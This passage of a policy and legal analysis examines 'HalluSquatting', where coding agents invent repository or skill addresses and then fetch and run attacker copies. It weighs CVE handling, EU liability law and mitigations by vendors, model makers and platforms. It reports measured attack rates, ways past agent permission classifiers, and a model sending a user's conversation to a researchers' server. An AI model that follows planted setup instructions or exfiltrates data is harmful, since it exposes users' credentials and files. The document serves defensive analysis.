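Vendors have a better argument against issuing a CVE or an advisory when the flaw is a model's tendency. No vendor can promise that a particular version of a model has stopped inventing owners for new GitHub projects, so a record would have to list nearly every model. A security team that received the alert could do little except restrict its agents, and people who got too many such alerts would start ignoring the useful ones. Scanners would also have trouble finding the affected copies, because most models run on their makers' servers and can change without anyone installing anything.

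The CVE programme's rules only partly address this argument. A flaw can get a CVE without a fix, but the record must name at least one affected product and, ideally, the fixed versions. The rules also allow CVEs for flaws in purely hosted services, with a special tag. They recommend a CVE when people other than the vendor need to act or reassess their risk. This fits invented addresses quite well, since users can turn off automatic approval or look up an address themselves.

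The argument about versions is also much weaker for agents than for models, because a harness has version numbers. In the HalluSquatting tests, a later version of Cursor CLI gave far fewer wrong addresses when asked to clone librepods, so Cursor could have advised users of the older version to update. But the later version still usually failed on a differently worded request. A CVE record can mark a version only as affected, unaffected or unknown, so the success rates would have to go in the description.

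In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injections, should get a CVE, according to CVE Board minutes. The group thought that most problems arise in the applications, not the models, which would suggest that agent vendors are responsible. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

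Since then, the programme has been busy with a different problem, the many flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on this, which reached no clear consensus on how far the programme should change, according to the CVE Program (2026). Daniel Larson of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, described cases where nobody was sure who should assign the CVE number, such as flaws in abandoned projects.

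### One report for several companies

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts flaws whether or not they count as vulnerabilities. It covers any behaviour that violates a safety or security policy or has other undesirable effects, as well as harm that has already happened. A hallucinated address would qualify even without a fix or proof that an attacker had used it.

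The reporter first answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. A report has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required. CISA's form requires at least 18 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd requires four of its seven. Short forms are easier to fill in but tend to omit details that triagers need.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report. The reporter can keep it or send it in one step to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. The team developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and MITRE, among others. For the attack on Cursor running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a researcher would ideally send the same report to Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub. Each company would then judge the same evidence, which may not have been true of the ten replies to the HalluSquatting report.

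That depends on the right companies taking part. The team consulted AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but no company that mainly supplies an agent, as Cursor did at the time. Companies can still refuse reports made with the form. In the team's own comparison, nine of the 12 existing systems have a public disclosure route of their own, but FLARE-AI does not. A reporter can send the report to a database that publishes incidents, but users' scanners look for CVEs.

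A CNA could combine the two approaches under the existing rules by assigning a CVE to the agent and using the description to name the models tested, the settings and how often the attack worked. It would have to keep those figures current, because a vendor can change a hosted model's behaviour at any time.

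## Does the law already say who is liable?

If an attacker takes over a user's computer, liability law and the user's contract with the vendor determine whether the vendor owes the user anything. Bounty rules only cover which researchers the vendor pays, and CVE rules which flaws get a public number, so closing a report as out of scope doesn't settle what the vendor owes its customers.

The most specific answers come from two European Union laws. The revised Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products, and its rules on software are due to apply from 9 December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security duties for products, and since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in late 2025, according to *The EU's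 Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Most other claims over harm from AI depend on national law.

### Which agents the new rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products first marketed in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December.

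A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026)). On 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026)), and Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Victims in a country that misses the deadline will probably have to rely on its old law for a while.

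Products marketed before December 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An update brings an old product under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification". Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the danger. A routine release of a coding agent would probably not qualify. A release that let the agent install software without asking might, but the answer could depend on what the vendor wrote in a risk assessment that no user has seen.

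Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. Its Law Commission proposed this in October 2026 and is taking comments until 14 January 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026)).

### When an agent counts as defective

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. But information is not a product, so the distinction in Google's bounty rules between bad content and harmful actions may matter in court too. A vendor whose chatbot recommends an invented package can argue that it only supplied information. That argument is much weaker if the vendor's agent installs the package, because the software's own actions then cause the damage.

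A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how other products will affect it, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the law, weaken several reasons vendors have given for refusing bounty reports. A manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so "all models sometimes do this" is a poor defence. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes reasonable human lapses, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Since users approve nearly all permission prompts, a vendor would struggle to argue that a careless approval was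 unforeseeable.

An agent's mistake is not automatically a defect. The standard is what the public is entitled to expect, and a court might decide that people know language models make things up. A better later version does not prove that the earlier one was defective, so a claimant could not win a case just by showing that Cursor CLI improved between January and April.

Vendors can also use the *development risk defence*, which protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence doesn't cover defects that are known but can't be fixed, so vendors' frequent argument that no one can eliminate prompt injection doesn't support it. Researchers have published on both prompt injection and invented names for years. Finland's draft law omits the defence (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States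 Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

If a criminal exploits a defect in a product, the vendor still owes the injured person full compensation. A court can reduce that amount, possibly to nothing, if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install a security update.

Proof may be easier under the directive than in a bounty programme. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption. In a case about an AI system, the person does not have to explain how the system works. The directive also has no equivalent to the rule in OpenAI's safety programme that an attack must succeed half the time.

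Courts can also order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. That could include internal logs like those Uzonyi needed to show that ChatGPT had leaked another person's data. German courts can also order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as software suppliers, although A&O Shearman notes that these companies can withhold trade secrets. A German court hearing a case against an agent vendor could therefore ask the model maker for evidence too.

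### Maria at home

Suppose Maria lives in Germany and uses an agent that first reached the market in 2027. While working on a hobby project on her own laptop, she asks the agent for the charting tool by name. The agent fetches the criminal's copy and runs the program inside it. The program deletes her family photos, copies her messages and banking password, and damages the laptop's system so badly that a shop has to repair it. The criminal then takes €2,000 from her account.

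The attacker is liable but probably out of reach. Maria's most obvious claim is against the agent vendor as the manufacturer. The vendor is also liable for defective components it built in or agreed to. A model the vendor offers inside its agent probably counts as a component, even if another company hosts it, because the agent cannot work without it. If the vendor is outside the EU, Maria can also claim against its importer or any authorised representative it has appointed in the EU.

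She could also sue the model maker if the model was defective and made the agent defective. Both companies would then be liable for the whole loss, and either could recover a share from the other. Vendors could reject the HalluSquatting report by blaming one another's products, but that would not work against Maria if both products were defective. The model maker could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design. Anthropic could argue that Cursor should have made its agent look up every address before fetching anything. If Maria had connected a model she chose herself, the agent vendor could reply that it had only made the connection possible, which does not count as consent.

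GitHub, or any other platform that hosted the hostile copy, would probably not be liable under the directive. An online platform is liable only if it lets consumers buy from traders, leads them to believe that the product comes from the platform or someone under its control, and fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. A free download from a stranger's account is unlikely to meet these conditions.

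Free open-source software is exempt if its supplier offers it outside commercial activity. The volunteer who wrote the genuine charting tool is therefore exempt. The exemption could also cover the supplier of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, depending on how that supplier makes money. Software offered at no charge can still be commercial, for instance if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a free component into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that component.

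Maria's case is fairly strong because she never chose the hostile copy, though the vendor might argue that she was at fault because she approved the command or had turned approval off. Tom would have a harder case, but he could point out that vendors advertise the kind of security check he asked for.

Even if Maria wins on all these points, the directive covers only some of her losses:

| Loss | Maria's own laptop, at home | Her employer's laptop, at work |
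|---|---|---|
| Private photos deleted, with no free way to restore them | Yes | Yes, for Maria herself |
| Work files deleted | No | No |
| Damaged laptop | Probably, even if she sometimes works on it | No |
| Money taken with a stolen password | Probably not | Probably not for Maria, and no for the firm |
| Leaked messages or access keys | No, though data protection law may help with personal data | No, with the same exception |

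Liability for the laptop is uncertain because the directive does not define damage to property, and a court might treat a corrupted operating system as a repairable data problem. Liability for the stolen money is uncertain because pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and the directive does not specify whether a bank balance counts as property. The rule for files is clearer. The directive excludes data that Maria uses for work, even if she also uses them privately, but it covers a laptop she uses for both.

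These gaps matter a great deal for coding agents because the directive is strongest on the kind of damage these attackers are least likely to cause. Criminals have little reason to delete family photos when they can quietly copy credentials, as PhantomRaven's packages did.

### Maria at work

Suppose the same thing happens on a laptop that Maria's employer owns and uses only for business, and the program deletes a client's project and copies the firm's access keys. The directive gives the firm no claim, because only natural persons can receive compensation under it. Maria could claim only for her own losses, such as private photos she kept on the machine. Whether the firm can recover its much larger loss depends on its contract with the agent vendor and on ordinary national law, under which it may have to prove that the vendor was careless.

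The firm could itself become a defendant if the agent installed a hostile package and the firm shipped it in its own commercial software, because the firm would then be the manufacturer of a defective product. A customer whose private files the package destroyed could sue the firm, and the attacker's involvement would not reduce what the firm owed. The firm might struggle to recover the money from the agent vendor under the directive, because the agent was a tool for making the product, not a component of it.

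### What vendors' terms can still change

GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor have all said publicly that users are responsible for what they let an agent read or run. But the directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to an injured person. These statements therefore could not remove Maria's claim if she was using the agent at home, even if the vendor wrote them into its terms of service. They could still affect the result, because courts consider how a vendor presented its product and whether the user ignored clear instructions.

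Contract terms matter far more when the agent is used at work. The ban covers only claims under the directive, so national law decides whether a vendor can cap what it owes a firm for stolen keys or lost code. The directive also lets agent vendors and model makers agree in advance how to split the cost of a claim. A small software company can agree with the manufacturer that uses its component that the manufacturer won't reclaim the money from it, as long as this does not affect the injured person.

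### The duty to report attacks

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) protects firms as well as private users, but it does not compensate anyone. It is a regulation, so it applies without national laws to implement it. Most of its security duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, including attacks on products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the law calls stewards, have until December 2027 (Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026)).

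A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and this notice could reach some people who currently don't learn of a flaw because it has no CVE or advisory.

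A researcher's demonstration does not trigger this duty, so the HalluSquatting report would not have triggered it even if the law had already applied, but a real attack on Maria could. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that an attacker can exploit, with no exception for hallucinations. An agent's tendency to fetch invented addresses and follow instructions it finds there seems to fit this definition.

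Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that lead to malicious code running on a user's system. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises a manufacturer's channel for security updates. The tampered extension that an attacker put on Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 closely resembles that case. It is less clear whether one user's agent running one hostile program would count as a severe incident, because the vendor's own systems were not compromised.

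The law is also less clear about models than the Product Liability Directive is. The law covers remote processing that a manufacturer designs or takes responsibility for, which probably includes Anthropic's model when it runs inside Claude Code, but not cloud services that others develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If Cursor's agent calls a model that Anthropic hosts, Cursor must report exploited flaws in the agent, but might argue that a flaw in the model is not part of its product. Anthropic might reply that a hosted model is a service and falls under a different EU law on network security. The same model would probably count as a component of the agent if Maria sued for compensation.

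The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal may change reporting rules again by creating a single entry point for several kinds of incident report. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the CRA among the laws affected, but a German industry statement in the Bundestag lobby register calls on lawmakers to add it, which suggests the proposal omits it. A separate amendment has aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the CRA since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

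The CRA could affect bounty desks sooner than any of these changes. According to Mondaq's description of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware of an attack when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty, and a report from a customer or partner can start that assessment. Suppose Maria's employer sends the vendor records showing that a criminal used a hallucinated address to take over her laptop. Even if a triager closes the report because hallucinations are out of scope, the vendor may still be legally required to investigate it promptly and, if the evidence holds up, to send its first warning within a day.

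## Who is best placed to fix it?

Compensation and legally required reports come after an attack. Preventing one requires a change before an agent downloads a stranger's copy of librepods. The vendors that rejected the HalluSquatting report mostly named a change somebody else could make, and they were often right that the other party could help. Users, agent vendors, model makers and code platforms can all reduce the harm, but by different amounts and with different levels of effort and expense.

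### Four factors that multiply

The harm from one squatted name depends on how many people ask for the genuine project, how often their agents fetch the attacker's copy, how often an agent then obeys the instructions in it, and how much damage the agent's permissions allow. As a rough formula:

harm = requests × fetch rate × execution rate × damage per machine

Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI with xAI's Grok Code. The agent fetched the researchers' copy in 17 of 20 runs and ran the hostile code in 6 of those 17. At those rates, if 1,000 people made the same request, about 850 agents would fetch the copy and 300 would run the code. If the fetch rate fell to 5.6%, the error rate the researchers measured when they asked an April 2026 version of Cursor CLI to "clone" librepods, only 56 agents would fetch the copy and about 20 would run the code.

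These figures are only illustrative, because the 5.6% comes from a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody has published how often that model obeys planted instructions in Cursor CLI. The 5.6% is also just one wrong address in 18 usable answers, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 27%, or almost 100 compromised machines. Librepods was also a fairly easy case. Across five projects, the same model and wording gave a wrong address 12% of the time, which would mean about 42 machines.

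Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the harm, but some are harder to cut than others. To get from 300 machines to 20 without changing the fetch rate, the model would have to obey planted instructions about 2.3% of the time instead of 35%, which was already the lowest execution rate among the coding agents tested.

| Factor | Who controls it most directly | Who else affects it |
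|---|---|---|
| Requests | Users, who can give a full address instead of a name | Attackers, who choose popular projects |
| Fetch rate | The agent vendor, which can require a lookup | The model maker, through training, and the platform, through its rules on names |
| Execution rate | The model maker, through training | The agent vendor, through approval rules |
| Damage | The agent vendor, through the sandbox, and the user or operator, who decides which keys the agent can reach | The model maker, if the model refuses some harmful actions |

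### Looking before fetching

The agent vendor is best placed to reduce the fetch rate. Its harness handles both the user's request and the address the model supplies, so it can compare the two before anything reaches the machine. The vendor can also ship this check to all its users in one release, whichever model they use.

Spira and colleagues suggest several ways to make an agent search before it downloads. The mildest is to show the model example plans that do so. The strictest is to change the download tool so that it won't fetch anything until a search has taken place. Examples only make a search more likely, while a rule in the harness applies every time.

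A comparison of two versions of Cursor CLI shows how much that difference matters. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate fell from at least 65% to 5.6% when the agent was asked to "clone" librepods, but it was still 60% when asked to "write" the cloning command and 90% when asked to "print" it. Something had made the model search more often for one kind of request, but it could still skip the search.

A rule on downloads would not cover all of these cases, because the agent downloads nothing when a user asks it to print a command and then runs that command by hand. The vendor would therefore need to check the addresses its agent writes out as well as the ones it fetches.

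Such a check would be easier to build than most of the harness's defences. RyotaK found around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system, but those were ways for an attacker to disguise a command. When a model invents an address, it hasn't yet read any of the attacker's text, so the attacker can't steer it around the check. A rule that recognises ordinary download commands would catch most of these mistakes.

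Deciding what the rule should look for is harder. Checking that the address exists doesn't help, because the attacker has registered it. The harness has to work out whether the address belongs to the project the user meant, and in the Cursor CLI experiments some answers were still wrong after a search. Many of those errors seem to involve one project that shares its name with others. When asked to clone it, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55% of runs.

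In such cases the agent should ask the user. Spira and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which an assistant lists the matching skills and lets the user choose, but they never observed it. Maria may not remember who owns the charting tool, but she could probably tell a project with 24,000 stars from a week-old copy with none, which is much easier than deciding whether to approve an unfamiliar command.

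The best objection to compulsory searching is that it exposes the agent to more third-party content. A search result can contain planted instructions, and an attacker can try to make the hostile copy rank highly, as the researchers' own copies did on ClawHub. The vendor could avoid much of this exposure by having the harness read the platform's records directly and pass the model only a few facts, such as the owner, creation date and number of stars. Attackers may be able to fake some of those facts, and a genuine project created yesterday would look suspicious. But a false alarm only makes the user answer one question, while a missed copy can expose every password on the machine.

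Some vendors have added related protections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode's classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

The classifier's default rules cover both the wrong download and what happens after it. They let the agent install packages listed in a project's *manifest*, the file naming its required packages. But the developer Simon Willison quotes a line excluding "agent-chosen package names" from this permission because of the risk of squatting. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a set of notes on the feature, lists running scripts from cloned repositories among the actions blocked by default.

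These rules are sensible but have two weaknesses. First, the permission for manifests applies unless the agent has changed the file in the current session. If a model invented a package name yesterday and the user saved it in the manifest, it would count today as the project's own choice. Something similar happened with react-codeshift, which spread because people copied an invented name into their own files. Second, the classifier is itself a model, and in July Milanov and Khlaaf got a hostile program past it. Nobody has published a test of HalluSquatting against Claude Code, so the effect of these rules on invented names is unknown.

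Cursor also uses a classifier by default. Its documentation now describes the classifier and its lists of allowed commands as best-effort guardrails rather than hard security boundaries, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). That description is fair, but it may make it harder for a researcher who bypasses these guardrails to claim that Cursor broke a promise.

### What training can change

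The case for holding the model maker responsible is that the error starts in the model. Most leading agents run on models from a few companies, so one improvement could reach many products. Training also strongly affects how often an agent runs planted code. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex did so less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

However, a model maker can't correct one wrong address by editing a line in a file, because the model produces addresses from patterns spread across its whole training. Piao and colleagues call it an open question whether models can be "patched" at all.

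If Anthropic trained its next model on the correct owner of librepods, that model would still have to guess the owners of newer projects. Suppressing the most common wrong address would not be enough either, because the model could give another wrong one. When Spira and colleagues asked bare models for the addresses of the ten recent projects 100 times each, a model gave about 30 different addresses for the same project on average, and in one case 91.

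It would be better to train the model to look up an address it does not know. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did this and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not. Anthropic made both models, so it evidently can produce one that does this, although the study does not show whether it trained for this deliberately.

If the model cannot search, it could leave the owner blank. Five of the six bare models sometimes did this, writing a placeholder such as "username" in up to 12% of their answers. The researchers count this as an error, but it is much safer than a plausible wrong name because the command does not work and the user can see why.

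The main objection to relying on training is that the model maker does not control the environment the model runs in. A model can't search if the harness gives it no search tool, and text the harness adds to the model's instructions can mislead it, as ClawHub's installation guidance seems to have done in OpenClaw.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions also has limits. In the tests that ran hostile code through coding agents, the project's introductory file read like ordinary setup notes and contained nothing addressed to an AI. Coding agents have to follow such notes to set up software, so a model that ignored them all would be of little use. A model that resists one kind of attack may also not resist another. GPT-5.4 Codex refused to run the hostile code in some tests, but in all ten tests of a different attack, it sent the user's conversation to the researchers' server.

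### Taking the name away from the attacker

A code platform is the only party that can protect every agent at once, including old versions that nobody updates and agents running on open-source models. GitHub, for example, could block anyone from creating a repository at the wrong address, so that the download fails, or redirect that address to the genuine project, so that the user gets what they asked for.

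GitHub already does both of these things for a different problem. When an account changes its name, someone else could take the old name and receive downloads meant for the original owner. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, GitHub prevents this by permanently retiring the old combination of owner and repository name if the repository is public and was cloned more than 100 times, or used more than 100 times in GitHub Actions, in the week before the change. It also retires the combination if the repository contains an action listed on GitHub's marketplace. When an owner renames only the repository, GitHub redirects downloads from the old address to the new one, as described in *Renaming a repository*.

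The retirement rule covers only names that were once in use, and GitHub does not appear to have extended it to names that models invent. But it shows that GitHub can block one combination of owner and project without banning the account name or stopping others from using the project name. GitHub already uses a project's popularity to decide which names to protect.

For some projects, blocking a few addresses would catch a large share of the wrong answers. When Spira and colleagues asked seven models in Cursor CLI for the command to clone librepods, a single wrong address made up 51% of the answers on average, and the next most common wrong one made up 5%. For other projects, the answers were more spread out. Across the ten recent projects, the five most common addresses for each made up 24% to 84% of what the bare models produced.

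Platforms could find these addresses by prompting the models, as the researchers did, though they would have to repeat this for each new model. Tracking failed downloads may be simpler. When an agent tries to download a repository that does not exist, the request reaches the platform's servers, so GitHub could presumably see which missing addresses agents request most and block those first. Neither method would help when a model names an account that already exists.

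The researchers also suggest a more drastic rule that would make every repository name unique, so that nobody could reuse the name "librepods" under another account. This would inconvenience ordinary users. People usually contribute to a project by making a *fork*, a copy under their own account that normally keeps the project's name. Every fork would need a new name, and so would thousands of unrelated projects that share a name. The rule could even help attackers, who could claim a name early and lock out the genuine project.

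Experience on ClawHub suggests that unique names would not solve the problem. Every skill there already had a unique identifier, according to the study, but the assistants still went wrong because they asked for identifiers that nobody had used.

GitHub's best argument against reserving names is that it would become responsible for dealing with other companies' model errors indefinitely. It might also take a name from someone with a good reason to use it. Both problems would be smaller if GitHub blocked only specific combinations of owner and project, and lifted the block once newer models had learned the correct address. Even so, blocking names would reduce the pressure on the companies whose products make the mistakes.

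ClawHub has moved further than GitHub. OpenClaw 2026.8.1 keeps track of the publisher, version, scan result and exact source of the selected skill until installation finishes, even when two skills share a name. Before installation, it also shows ClawHub's audit of that release, with a verdict of Safe, Review or Blocked (OpenClaw, *v2026.8.1*). The command-line tool refuses malicious or blocked releases, but for a Review verdict it prints the audit and continues (OpenClaw, *Skills CLI*). Releases from official publishers skip the check.

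These changes make it harder for an attacker to substitute one skill for another after the user or the assistant has picked one, but they do less to prevent picking the wrong skill in the first place. If the model picks the wrong publisher, OpenClaw will keep tracking that publisher. The audit gives an attentive person a chance to notice the mistake, but the scan may find nothing in a well-disguised skill. If someone files a claim, ClawHub's staff can also add an alias or redirect for a disputed name, according to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*.

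### How registries handle misspelled names

Attackers were *typosquatting* long before language models existed. They register a name that people are likely to type by mistake, such as a popular package's name with two letters swapped. Although the user makes the error, package registries have taken on some of the work of preventing harm.

Registries can tie names to verified owners. On npm, only an organisation's authorised members can publish packages under its name, according to eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. ClawHub documented a similar rule but did not enforce it consistently, which let outsiders publish plugins that looked official. Registries can also prevent the reuse of harmful names, as npm does with placeholders for names that once carried malware.

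Registries find it much harder to reserve names after other people have registered them. In a discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved name prefixes in Python's package registry, one developer objected that unrelated people already owned packages with those prefixes, so a reserved prefix would give users very little assurance. Another replied that a reservation would at least stop new packages from using the prefix, and that the registry could mark the older ones differently. A platform that waits until attackers hold the invented names would face the same problem.

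The precedent supports asking platforms to help, but not leaving the whole job to them. The registry is an obvious place to catch human typos because nobody can correct everyone who mistypes a name. But when an agent gets a name wrong, its vendor can change the product. Similarity checks would also work less well on agents' mistakes, because a misspelling resembles the real name, while an invented owner may have nothing in common with the genuine one.

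### What users can do

The case for relying on users is that they know what they want and decide what the agent can reach. If they supply the full address, the model doesn't have to guess it. Some products make this easier. The website for Nous Research's agent Hermes has install buttons that pass along a skill's exact source instead of what the company's *Skills System* calls "an ambiguous bare name". But the buttons only help people who start from the website, and much of the appeal of an agent is not having to do that.

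Users can also pin software to one exact version, but this protects them only if that version is safe. If Maria pins the criminal's copy of her charting tool, she will get that copy every time. The agent must also enforce the pin, which four agents failed to do in the Plugin4Shell case.

The most common advice to users is to review commands. After the HalluSquatting study appeared, Forkast relayed advice to avoid modes that skip permission prompts altogether. But users approve nearly all prompts, and Anthropic has now replaced most of them with a classifier that it considers better at reviewing commands, so it can hardly expect users to catch what the classifier misses. Spira and colleagues likewise regard human review as increasingly impractical because agents are becoming more widely used and more autonomous.

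Isolation is more useful, because it limits the damage even if everything else fails. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* described a sandbox that, at launch, let commands read the user's files but not use the network or write outside the project and a temporary folder. In the 1,000-request example, 300 agents would still run the hostile code, but the code could not send the passwords it found to the attacker. The protection ends if the user approves a request to leave the sandbox, or lets commands use the network automatically.

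Downloading a project requires the network, so blocking access completely is rarely practical. Cursor now lets users list the domains that sandboxed commands may reach, and administrators on its enterprise plan can impose a list on everyone. Anthropic similarly lets organisations tell Claude Code's classifier which repositories and domains they trust. A list of domains does little to lower the fetch rate, because a list that permits GitHub also permits the wrong GitHub address. It is better at stopping stolen data from leaving, although an attacker may be able to send data out through a permitted site, as Meged did with Claude Code Action. A list of trusted repositories is more precise but takes more work to maintain.

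Operators of unattended agents have the most to gain from isolation. The small firm that lets an agent label bug reports could keep its access keys out of the job, which would protect the keys whatever the model did. But an agent often needs access to be useful. For example, a personal assistant has to read its owner's messages to answer them, which means it could also leak them.

### Who chose the source?

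Vendors often assign this work to users through a shared responsibility model, which assumes the user chose the source. Tom did, but Maria chose only a project, and her agent chose the address.

Vendors can build this distinction into their products, as auto mode's rules already do by treating a package that the project lists differently from one that the agent picks. Yet Anthropic closed the HalluSquatting report partly by classing squatting on invented names as dependency hijacking, a category that doesn't make the distinction. The company could judge reports about its own agent by who supplied the exact name. The user should answer for the choice if they typed the full address, but the vendor should if the user gave only the project's name and the agent supplied the rest.

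People who tell an agent to find and install something accept that it may choose a poor product, since, as a vendor could argue, everyone knows that models make mistakes. If Maria had asked for any good charting tool and got a poor one, she would have little to complain about. But she asked for a specific tool, and in doing so she did not accept the risk that the agent would install a stranger's tool with a similar name.

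Responsibility is harder to assign in some cases. If several projects share a name and the agent guesses which one the user meant, the user could have prevented the guess by being more specific, and the vendor could have prevented it by having the agent ask. If an invented name came from a file that somebody else published, as with react-codeshift, the publisher shares the responsibility, but the agent could still have caught the error by looking up the name.

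The measurements suggest starting with the agent vendor. A lookup can cut the fetch rate for every model the agent uses, the vendor can enforce it in code, and the user does not have to notice anything. Platforms could then block the addresses that agents still get wrong, and model makers could reduce how often agents obey what they fetch. None of them needs to wait for the others, and some companies fill several of these roles. Microsoft owns GitHub and supplies Copilot, so it could have Copilot check GitHub's records before downloading a project.
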